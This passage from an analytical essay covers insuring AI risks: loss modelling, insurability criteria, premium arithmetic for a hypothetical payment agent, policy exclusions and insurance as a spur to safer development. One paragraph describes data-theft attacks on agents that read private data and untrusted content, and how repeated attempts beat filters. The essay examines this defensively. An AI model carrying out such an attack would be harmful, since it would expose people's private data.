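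**Expert judgment.** Experts can estimate steps that nobody can count or test. MIT asked 272 experts to rank AI risks by severity, responsibility and vulnerability. But a ranking doesn't give an insurer a probability. An expert who ranks cyberattack above misinformation might think it twice as serious or a thousand times as serious. Asking experts for numerical ranges solves this problem, and the most detailed recent risk models use such ranges.

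### Modelling AI-assisted cyberattack

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step procedure for estimating how much harm AI adds to an existing danger. It breaks the risk of a cyberattack into a chain of factors, including how often each attacker tries, which tactics an attack requires, how likely each tactic is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Analysts first estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate the uplift, meaning the change AI makes to each factor.

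Uplift multiplies across the steps of an attack, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year. An attack needs three tactics to work in sequence, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, so 10% of attempts succeed. If each success does $200,000 of damage, the 50 successful attacks cost $10 million a year. If AI raises the three rates to 60%, 60% and 70%, the overall success rate rises to 25.2%. Annual damage rises to $25.2 million, about two and a half times as much, even though no single tactic's success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points.

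Experts estimate uplift by judging how each number would change as AI systems reach particular levels on measurable indicators such as benchmark scores. Because the experts are unsure, they give ranges. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how widely the total could vary.

The simulation matters because multiplying the experts' middle estimates understates the average loss. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of four quantities (the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage) lies within a factor of three of their middle estimate. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total loss is a factor of nine either way, or about $1.1 million to $90 million for a middle estimate of $10 million. The average is about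 $24 million, because the high outcomes are much further from $10 million than the low ones. An insurer has to cover the average, so a premium based on the middle estimate would be less than half of what it needs.

If the experts are too optimistic about one factor, they may well be too optimistic about all of them. In the extreme case where all four errors move together, the 90% range runs from about $120,000 to $810 million.

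*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar approach to a set of attack scenarios. Its indicators are Cybench, a collection of problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which tests AI on real software flaws that companies have paid people to find. The model separates AI's effect on the success of attacks from its effect on their number and targets. It represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of one event can depend on the outcome of another. Such a network could represent the agent and its checker correctly, but only if the analyst knew to link them.

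The weakest part of both risk models is the step from a benchmark score to success in a real attack, because it relies on opinion and because a benchmark stops being informative once AI systems solve nearly all of it. The cyberattack study collects estimates from both people and language models and compares them. Using language models makes the process much easier to repeat, but agreement among them is weak evidence because they learned from much of the same text.

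A developer's insurer would also have to estimate the chance that a victim traces the attack to the developer's system and wins a claim. If that happened for 1% of the $25.2 million in damage, the insurer would pay $252,000.

### Berliner's criteria

A good estimate of expected loss does not by itself make a risk insurable. The risk must also do reasonably well on Berliner's nine criteria for insurability. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, an international research body for the insurance industry, applies these criteria to generative AI.

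| Criterion | What insurance needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without validation, chance failures look much like systematic faults |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | Failures in health care or finance could spread widely |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be expensive |
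| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate a rate | Data are scarce, though this should improve in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer does not know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check a customer's safeguards |
| Premium | It covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes the price up, especially for small firms |
| Cover limits | They are high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to promise large sums |
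| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Policymakers may object to cover for harmful or biased content |
| Legality | The law permits the cover and is reasonably clear | Copyright, liability and AI laws are changing |

Jia and colleagues single out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the most serious problems. CSIS cites the same assessment but lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the outright failures. The original is the better source, and the difference matters because a shortage of past losses should ease as AI use grows, whereas more experience won't make an expensive kind of loss cheaper.

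Some evidence supports the concern about information asymmetry. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who help decide on corporate insurance in six countries, and more than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks. Interest was higher among firms that used the technology heavily or had already suffered severe failures. Adverse selection would tend to produce this pattern, although a careful firm that had learned from a failure would also want cover.

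The Geneva Association describes its ratings as subjective and intended for discussion. It also finds older kinds of AI, which classify or predict within a defined task, considerably easier to insure. A tool's predictions about whether borrowers will repay can be checked against what the borrowers later do, but there is no equally simple way to score everything a general chatbot might write. "Generative AI" is therefore a rather broad category to judge insurable or uninsurable as a whole. The same model could produce a false sentence in a marketing email and a fault in a hospital's diagnostic system, which have very different maximum losses.

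### Fifty-five perils, one at a time

Leung and colleagues work at a finer level. They compared their 55 perils with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusion regimes, as the market stood in May 2026, which gives 1,430 combinations. For 969 of them, the insurer had no public position or the product had nothing to do with the peril. Of the other 461, public materials described the peril as covered in 243, were unclear in 127, and excluded it in 91.

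Just over half of the visible positions were offers of cover, but this overstates how much protection exists. The researchers counted a peril as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and say checking the contracts would give a substantially lower figure. The count also gives a small specialist product the same weight as an exclusion that could apply to thousands of ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. State regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses, according to a press report cited by CSIS.

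AIUC, which sells AI insurance, claims that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent cover. That figure is not directly comparable with the lower share of unclear cases, because Leung and colleagues count combinations of perils and products, while AIUC's figure concerns how much exposure insurers carry. Some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

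Another limitation of RAND's study of insurance filings is that it covers only the admitted market, meaning insurers that hold ordinary state licences. Leung and colleagues note that several specialist AI products are surplus-lines policies, which insurers sell outside that system. The filings therefore probably show more clearly where cover is disappearing than where it is growing.

Leung and colleagues also condensed Berliner's criteria into six and applied them to individual perils:

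| Peril | Random | Measurable | Independent | Limited maximum | Affordable | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (false output) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model drift (accuracy falls as conditions change) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Shadow AI (staff use unapproved tools) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
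| AI-washing (a company misrepresents its use of AI) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Many firms relying on one developer's model | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

The ratings for hallucination seem too generous. Leung and colleagues call these losses independent because one company's chatbot can give a false answer without affecting another's. But their examples of reliance on a shared model include an update that makes the model hallucinate for every company using it. Such reliance is really a reason other perils can strike many customers at once, rather than a separate peril. Giving it its own row lets hallucination pass the independence test, much as measuring the checker separately from the agent gave the checker a 10% miss rate.

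Deliberate attacks raise a different problem for the randomness criterion. An AI agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. Leung and colleagues report that filters recognise about 95% of known attacks on such agents. If each of 20 attempts independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker decides how many times to try and can invent attacks that the filter has never seen, so the insurer can't treat the 5% as a stable failure rate. Removing any one of the agent's three abilities blocks this route to data theft, and Leung and colleagues sensibly recommend doing so before buying cover.

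A companion study to the matrix compared the 55 perils with 3,054 reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Insurers claimed to cover model drift in seven products, though it had no recorded incidents. They claimed to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent peril, in only three. This may be because insurers prefer to sell coverage for risks they can test, whether or not those risks cause much of the harm. But drift is a gradual loss of accuracy that rarely makes the news, so the incident databases may be missing it.

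### Which harms pass now

The harms that come closest to meeting the criteria are frequent, limited in cost and easy to trace. They include poor performance by a narrow prediction tool, a false answer that costs a customer a modest sum, and routine errors by an agent like the one in the example. Eling similarly considers operational errors with clear causes and limited losses manageable, as well as some liability claims and AI-enabled cyberattacks. He contributed to the Geneva Association's report, so his agreement with it is not independent confirmation. No one has yet tested these judgments against published claims.

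The agent example qualifies only under certain conditions. Twenty or even a hundred losses a year are enough to count, and $30,000 is a moderate sum. But if a faulty update raised the error rate to 1 in 100 and the checker still missed 10% of errors, the company would lose about $5 million a month. If nobody fixed the fault for a year, the loss would reach $60 million, which is more than the largest specialist limit CSIS found. An insurer could reasonably cover the agent if the policy had a firm limit and the company had to stop the agent when errors rose.

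Intellectual property claims are insurable for some companies but not for others. They are among the risks that insurers most often say their products cover, and a deployer facing one complaint about one image has a fairly ordinary legal risk. But a frontier developer can face a single claim on behalf of a huge number of copyright owners. Anthropic, for example, agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which CSIS says it is paying from its own balance sheet. Bias claims are also borderline, because a systematically biased hiring tool repeats the same wrong decision for every applicant it affects.

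Eling considers some exposures much harder to insure than others, including failures that hit many organisations at once, losses for which responsibility is unclear, and extreme scenarios with little historical data. AI-assisted cyberattacks include both these harder risks and more insurable ones. Insurers already cover ordinary attacks on individual businesses and can adjust their estimates as claims arrive, but they have no comparable experience of an attack that disables a country's power grid.

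### Signs of a bad decomposition

A wrong estimate for a common loss shows up fairly quickly. The original forecast for the agent was 20 missed errors a year, or fewer than two a month. If the company finds eight in the first month, the forecast is almost certainly too low, because at a true rate of 20 a year, a month with eight or more would occur about once in 3,000 months. But errors can take a while to surface, so a quiet first month is much weaker evidence that the forecast is right.

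The pattern of losses can be as informative as the total. If the agent goes ten months without a missed error and then has 20 in a week, the yearly total matches the forecast, but the losses probably share a cause, and the next such week could bring 200. It is a similar warning if a new safeguard should have cut losses by 90% but cuts them by only 10%, as the second checker did.

The list of perils can also be faulty. If merging two perils changes the total estimate, the analyst has probably counted some losses twice or left a gap between the two perils. If more and more claims end up under "other", the list is missing a peril, possibly one that nobody had thought of.

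All of these signs except the double counting depend on losses happening. Suppose an insurer expects a certain disaster once in 100 years, but the true rate is five times as high. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% if the insurer is right and 61% if it is wrong, so a decade without one would do little to show whether the estimate is right.

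## Setting a premium and the terms of cover

An insurer that accepts the original estimate for the payment agent, 20 missed errors a year at $30,000 each, expects to pay $600,000 a year in claims. It has to charge more than that because staff and brokers cost money and some years will have many more than 20 errors.

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly count is roughly the square root of the average. The square root of 20 is about 4.5, so the yearly loss has a standard deviation of about $134,000. Suppose the insurer adds 20% of that as a risk load and spends 25% of every premium on expenses:

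Premium = ($600,000 + 20% × $134,000) ÷ (1 − 25%) ≈ $836,000

Of this premium, $600,000 covers expected claims, $209,000 covers expenses, and the remaining $27,000 is the risk load, which pays the insurer for bearing the risk. The risk load would be larger if some errors cost far more than others. If one error in 20 cost $410,000 and the rest cost $10,000, the average cost per error would still be $30,000, but the standard deviation of total claims would triple to about $412,000 and the premium would rise to about $910,000.

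The original premium works out at 42 cents per task. If the company's use of the agent is growing, this figure is more useful than the total, because at 3 million tasks a year expected claims would be $900,000, more than the whole premium. Insurers typically judge a customer's size by its revenue or headcount, which might not change as use grows. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, recommends measuring use directly, for example by counting calls to the model.

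Trout led that paper, and Dattani and Kvist are among its co-authors, so AIUC has a stake in its advice. Its authors come from 28 organisations, including insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and only one author is from GovAI. The paper offers this pricing formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

For the agent, the first three terms are $30,000 × 1/100,000 × 2 million, or $600,000 again. The other three are multipliers for the system's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the chance that one fault hits many customers at once. The paper gives no values for these multipliers and notes that the greatest uncertainty is in the last one. Errors in the multipliers compound, so an insurer that set all three 25% too low would charge less than half the right premium.

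### When the insurer doubts its estimate

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 20% chance that the checker shares the agent's blind spots, which would raise the expected number of missed errors from 20 to 100 a year. The expected loss rises to $1.08 million. The standard deviation rises much more, to about $977,000, because the insurer is now unsure of the underlying rate of missed errors as well as the random variation from year to year. With the same loadings, the premium doubles to about $1.7 million.

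The insurer can also keep the price down by promising less:

| Insurer's response | Premium | Expected yearly loss left with the company if the checker shares the blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for the doubt | $1.7 million | $0 |
| Limit claims to $1 million a year | $960,000 | $2 million |
| Exclude errors caused by shared blind spots | $773,000 | $2.7 million |
| Refuse to insure | None | $3 million |

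The exclusion brings the premium below the original $836,000, but the company would be paying for cover against ordinary errors while still bearing the loss most likely to hurt it. A narrower definition of the insured event, such as "errors by the agent acting alone", could have the same effect even if the word "exclusion" never appears in the policy.

Charging for the doubt may drive away the safer customers. A company that has tested its checker and knows it works expects to lose $600,000 a year, so it may well decline to pay $1.7 million, while a company that knows its checker is faulty expects to lose $3 million and will gladly pay. If only companies with faulty checkers are left, the insurer has to charge about $4.1 million, and no company with a working checker will buy. This is called adverse selection, and it can make it sensible for an insurer to refuse cover even though it could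 calculate a price.

Customers' willingness to pay also limits the premium. In a Geneva Association survey that Trout and his co-authors cite, more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated generative AI cover. For a firm with a $200,000 insurance bill, 10% is $20,000, which would cover only a small part of the cost of insuring the payment agent.

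### Tests in place of claims

The insurer in this example needs to know only whether the checker shares the agent's blind spots. It could collect 50 of the agent's errors and test whether the checker catches them. The right premium is $836,000 if the checker misses about 5 and $4.1 million if it misses about 25. These results are so far apart that a sample of 50 would almost always show which premium is right, even though the company has never made a claim.

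AI underwriters rely on tests like this because they have little claims history. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* matches different tests to different parts of the price. Performance evaluations run the system on realistic tasks to estimate how often it fails. Red teaming, in which testers attack the system, indicates how bad a failure could be. In chaos testing, testers corrupt one component, such as one agent's output, to see whether the others contain or spread the damage. An insurer could use this to check whether safeguards depend on each other, the weakness that the checker's vendor missed.

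Insurers still use questionnaires. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, report that professional liability underwriters have begun to ask about acceptable-use policies, staff training and human review. The answers are cheap to collect, but they are often wrong, through misunderstanding or deliberate misstatement. They also describe the business at only one point in the year.

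Underwriters may also be too trusting. In a survey that Trout and his co-authors cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers do business, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is at best weak evidence that underwriters are too trusting.

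Certification can save an insurer from starting afresh with every customer. An independent auditor checks a company against a published standard, and several insurers can then use the result. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares four standards:

| Standard | Publisher | How often it changes | Required test scores | Treatment of false output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Every few years | None | No specific control |
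| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Every few years | None; voluntary, with no certificate | Recommends safeguards |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | None | General check on outputs |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Quarterly | Yes, tested quarterly | Requires specific safeguards |

AIUC-1 covers companies that build or deploy AI agents, but not the developers of the underlying models. Its rules on false output call for safeguards such as citations visible to users and filters that check whether an answer has a source. Because the standard is so detailed, it places a heavier burden on customers and keeps changing. AIUC employees helped write the comparison, which they disclose, and co-authors from outside AIUC reviewed it for fairness.

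The paper argues that insurers make good standard-setters because they lose money if a standard is too lax and lose customers if it is too strict. That reasoning applies to a certifier only to the extent that it pays when a system it certified fails.

A certificate may also help after an accident. Trout and his co-authors expect that when American courts decide whether a company was careless, they will look to the government's framework more than to ISO 42001, as they already do in cybersecurity. A certificate alone would almost never win the case, but the test records behind it could help the insurer defend its customer.

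### Which model, and how many losses

A test result applies only to the version tested. According to Bloomberg Law, some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the payment company declares its model in January and the developer replaces it in March, the new version may have no cover. This is reasonable from the insurer's side, since it based the premium on tests of the old model. But a company that accesses its model over the internet may not control when the model changes.

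Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Anthropic concedes in its share-offering documents that developers cannot fully control any given output, so a strict reading of such a clause might leave very little cover for anything built on a frontier model.

The policy also has to specify whether the errors caused by a single fault count as one loss or many. Suppose it has a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit for each loss, with no yearly cap, and one faulty update causes 200 missed errors of $30,000 each. The insurer pays $4 million (200 × $20,000) if each error is a separate loss, but $1 million if they all count as one. Courts have traditionally looked at whether events were close together in time and place, which helps little with software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that billions of dollars depended on whether the attack on the Twin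 Towers was one event or two, and suggests that AI policies specify which shared causes, such as a single bad dataset, make several losses count as one.

The same paper advises insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, because three developers supply more than 80% of the business market. A claims adjuster would then have to decide whether the model or the customer's set-up was at fault. One method is to run the same prompts through the bare model and see whether it makes the same mistake. That requires detailed logs, so an insurer will have trouble enforcing the exclusion unless it also requires customers to keep them.

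### What the specialists sell

Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million, a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal in an article republished by Hindustan Times. Munich Re does its own technical evaluation, as it did for the mortgage-screening tool that CSIS described.

Armilla relies more on outside evidence. *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026), an article on the company's own site, says that Armilla builds third-party assurance, evaluations and certificates into its underwriting, including alignment with ISO 42001. The article gives no coverage limits. If the comparison of standards above is fair, ISO 42001 would help Armilla judge how well a company is managed but would give it little information about how often the company's chatbot invents facts, so Armilla presumably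 relies heavily on the evaluations.

AIUC ties its insurance to the AIUC-1 standard, which involves quarterly testing. Both AIUC and Testudo, a British AI insurer, have links to Lloyd's. Hindustan Times gives no coverage limit for either company. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, says the biggest AI developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

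Cowbell, another insurer, has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, available from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy is designed to apply when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate output. It may cover runaway charges for AI use and misdirected transactions, which would probably include many of the payment agent's errors.

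Specialist products generally either add AI to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses, or stand alone and cover perils such as false output, leaked data and copyright infringement. Trout and his co-authors call these products expensive, scarce and often narrow, and say their limits are one or two orders of magnitude below what the largest business users will need. That implies a need for between $500 million and $5 billion of cover.

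### Silent cover

The broker Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry, according to Hindustan Times. An AIUC-led paper gives a similar figure, but three Aon employees co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation.

Silent cover can protect policyholders. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) explains that a policy for employment disputes may cover bias in an AI hiring tool, and that general or product liability insurance may cover a crash by an autonomous vehicle. Silent cover is less reliable in borderline cases. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a hypothetical AI scribe that invents a line in a patient's notes. If the doctor reads the note and misses the mistake, this is an ordinary malpractice claim. But if the note automatically fills in a prescription that no human checks, the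 malpractice insurer may argue that nobody performed a professional service.

If the payment company installed its agent after renewing an ordinary professional liability policy, its insurer might unknowingly take on $600,000 a year in expected claims without charging for them. The insurer would also learn little from paying the claims, since it would record them as ordinary professional errors.

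### The exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. (It is also known as ISO, but has nothing to do with ISO 42001.) It published a set of generative AI exclusions in July 2025, and three for general liability policies became available in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own description of them:

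- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work.

The phrase "arising out of" is broad. A building contractor who used AI for only one cost estimate on a job could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes this example from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors.

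Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for several specialist liability lines, bars claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Hamilton Select's exclusion for professional liability applies only to generative AI used by the policyholder, and Philadelphia Insurance's applies to content made with generative AI for someone else. National Law Review points out that ordinary office software now includes AI, so a broad enough exclusion gives the insurer an argument for denying any claim whose facts involve AI. But a broad exclusion can hurt the insurer, because courts read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

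### Filed is not the same as used

An exclusion removes cover only when an underwriter attaches it to a particular customer's policy. Before that, Verisk publishes the form, an insurer files it with a state regulator, and the filing takes effect.

The widely quoted figure of 2,369 exclusions counts the filings in force among 4,078 state-level records that Trades Coverage found up to 31 July 2026. Bloomberg Law describes these as general liability exclusions, but Rosanes (2026) reports that the review also covered other lines, including umbrella policies and professional liability. An insurer that files in many states presumably appears in the count many times. Rosanes cites the same number of records under the headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, but the number does not support that claim, since a filing might lead to thousands of amended policies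 or to none.

Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed the standard forms or their own equivalents by April. But AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral, and a spokesman later said the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. In July, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were using them. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) found in September that most insurers still had no explicit position.

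That may be changing as policies come up for renewal. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. The filings show that insurers have prepared to withdraw on a large scale, but are poor evidence of how many customers have lost cover.

In October Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, tried to stop AI exclusions from becoming normal. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that increased uncertainty and disputes. Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions, which could lose that insurer a lot of business.

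Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, repeated the warning to investors and said there had been very few claims so far. Saini also reports that Studer argued on the same call that AI mostly changes existing risks and will become impossible to separate from the chain of causes behind any loss. Marsh represents buyers, who want broad cover at no extra charge, but Studer's point about causes is still serious. If every business process involves some AI, an exclusion for anything arising out of AI would eventually exclude almost every loss.

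### Retreat or first stage

Insurers may have introduced the exclusions because they concluded that they cannot price AI risk. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, quoted by aicentral, thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model. Rosanes adds that when standard policies began to exclude cyber losses, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance, but that no insurer with an ordinary state licence offers a replacement for the AI cover now disappearing. Specialists do sell AI policies outside that system, though a small contractor may struggle to find or afford one.

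Another interpretation is that new kinds of insurance usually begin with exclusions like these. Standard policies once covered cyber losses too, without mentioning them, until insurers excluded those losses and left them to separate cyber policies. The law firm Fenwick sees AI following a similar path, but faster and with a more fragmented response. Verisk's Joe Lam, quoted by Jergler, argues that an underwriter who can exclude one exposure is more willing to accept the rest of the risk. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the cover that exclusions remove, which would create a market for the products he sells.

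An exclusion alone doesn't show that a risk can't be priced. An insurer may set a small shop's premium from the shop's floor area and sales, which gives it no sensible way to charge for a chatbot. Excluding the chatbot and selling separate cover for it would be better than covering it for free. The comparison with cyber insurance therefore seems right for losses confined to one company, and the new policies support it.

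The cyber precedent is much less encouraging for a fault in a shared model. Cyber insurers developed exclusions for state attacks, war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, often after heavy losses, and still use them. Some AI insurers seem to be starting with similar exclusions. Marketing AI Institute, a second-hand source, reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients. If AI insurance follows the same path, businesses will be able to insure their own agents' mistakes, but the largest correlated losses will stay mostly uninsured.

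### A plan for getting from exclusions to cover

Trout and his co-authors accept that exclusions correct a mispriced risk, but complain that they offer insurers no clear way back into the market. An insurer that excludes AI stops collecting the information it would need to insure AI later. They therefore propose an "AI insurance stack" with eight parts: shared incident data, catastrophe modelling, standards, contract wording, customer selection, pricing, monitoring, and incident and claims handling.

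Under some of the more specific proposals, regulators would set a date for ending silent cover and have insurers report how many AI policies they sell and for how much, so that counts of actual cover replace counts of filings. Industry bodies would publish model wording that separates agents from systems that only produce content, a distinction Verisk's definition of generative AI does not make. Insurers would keep technical specialists on call to stop a malfunctioning agent and restore a safe version, as cyber insurers do for breaches. They would also require a proper investigation before settling a major claim.

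The stack is hard to start because its parts depend on each other. Insurers need incident data to set prices, but much of the best data comes from claims on policies they have already priced. Shared data and catastrophe models also help every insurer, including those that did not pay for them, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

The paper's main precedent for pooling data is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists used insurers' malpractice claims to work out what was going wrong in operating theatres. The resulting safety measures helped to bring down deaths and premiums. Anaesthetists could still learn from claims over operations several years earlier, but loss records for AI agents go out of date quickly because, according to the paper, the length of task the agents can complete doubles about every four months. The paper therefore proposes that insurers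 rely on tests of the current system. Insurers can find out whether test scores predict claims well enough to set a premium only by selling policies and comparing the scores with what they later pay.

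## Making the price change what developers do

A premium can match future claims exactly without preventing any of them. The company with the payment agent could pay its $836,000 a year and keep missing 20 errors, while the insurer covered the losses and spread them across years and customers.

Suppose a new safeguard would halve the missed errors and cost $150,000 a year. Without insurance, the company would buy it, because it would save $300,000 in expected losses. With full cover at a fixed premium, the company would save nothing and so have no financial incentive to buy it, a problem known as moral hazard. A deductible of $10,000 per error would raise the saving to $100,000, which is still less than the safeguard costs. The insurer could restore the incentive by charging a customer with the safeguard about $425,000, a discount of roughly $410,000, but only if it could check that the safeguard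 worked.

### Harm with and without insurance

Trout's 2025 framework compares the harm an industry does when it buys insurance with the harm it would do under liability, market pressure and self-interest alone. It starts from the efficient level of care, the point beyond which another dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of harm. Distortions such as weak liability or reckless competition push companies below that level. Insurance then adds moral hazard, which lowers care further, while insurers' efforts to reduce losses raise it.

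Suppose an industry taking efficient care would cause $100 million of expected harm a year, but distortions raise this to $160 million. Moral hazard from insurance raises it further, to $190 million. If insurers' inspections and conditions prevent $50 million of that harm, the total falls to $140 million, which is $20 million less than without insurance. If they prevent only $20 million, the total is $170 million, which is $10 million more than without insurance.

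Without the distortions, the industry would have started at $100 million, and insurers could at best have cancelled the moral hazard they had introduced. Trout therefore looks for distortions before asking whether insurers can correct them.

### Why developers may take too little care

The textbook distortion is that companies are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay all the damages they might owe. Trout was surprised to conclude that this is probably not the main distortion here. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay that much themselves, so insurance would hardly change what they have at stake. It would matter more for start-ups, because a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt some of them.

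He gives more weight to competition. By one estimate he cites, OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly 150% of its revenue. Competition rewards research that makes a chatbot more reliable, because customers notice. Research on rare catastrophes attracts few customers, and much of the benefit goes to rivals that didn't pay for it. A start-up losing money may also worry more about falling behind than about an unlikely lawsuit.

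Developers also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and a comparable AI accident could do the same to every AI developer. Each developer therefore benefits from the others' precautions and would prefer not to pay for its own. Trout adds some psychological reasons why developers might take too little care. Founders tend to be optimistic, managers rarely stay long enough to be judged on a once-in-a-century accident, and the developer that moves fastest may well be the one that most underestimates the danger.

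The evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risk is only suggestive. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer said it should be prioritized "much more" when the examples of such research included biased decisions, and Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. But the survey measured opinions, and he does not estimate how large the distortions are. Nobody knows whether the starting point in the example above is $160 million or $105 million.

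Better pricing alone would not correct the distortions that competition causes. Trout accepts that if insurers only charged a fair premium, a developer would face the same trade-off between safety and speed as before. Insurers would make a difference by requiring safeguards, inspecting, refusing cover and paying for safety research. They don't care which developer wins the race, so they have no reason to accept more risk for the sake of speed. Trout expects this to produce a minimum standard of safety, which may still be below the efficient level.

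### When insurers make the effort

Insurers put more work into one large policy than into many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. For a small policy on a new risk, insurers usually offer limited cover and learn from the claims. But an insurer that could be ruined by the first claim has to study the causes of accidents and inspect its customers beforehand.

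In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer, so they keep the money saved when there are fewer accidents. Trout finds that most of the best-known successes of regulation by insurance involve mutuals. Specialist insurers also do well at this, because they can afford to employ experts in one industry.

Competition between insurers can weaken prevention. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price without having paid for the improvement. A monopoly insurer keeps the benefit, but under a negligence rule it may have an incentive to keep the whole industry's standards low. Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so lower standards could limit claims. Strict liability removes this incentive because it makes a company liable for harm regardless of how careful it was.

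Even a well-organised insurer struggles with harm that appears long after its cause and with deliberate attacks. Workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, too late for higher premiums to change the behaviour that had harmed them. Deliberate attacks are difficult because criminals adapt to whatever safeguards insurers require. This is a serious limitation for AI, since many of the catastrophes people fear involve someone misusing a model.

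### A broad mandate or a deep one

Trout does not expect a useful market for catastrophic cover to develop unaided. Developers would buy too little and insurers would exclude the worst risks. He compares two laws that would make cover compulsory:

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
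| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for dangers such as infrastructure failure or weapons of mass destruction |
| Who may sell the cover | Almost any insurer, including a pure captive | Insurers with a high financial rating; no pure captives |
| Likely behaviour of insurers | Compete on price and wait for claims | Model the risk and inspect beforehand |

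The broad mandate would be easier to introduce, because several insurers would probably compete to sell the policies. But the insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and Trout thinks insurance could do the most good for those risks.

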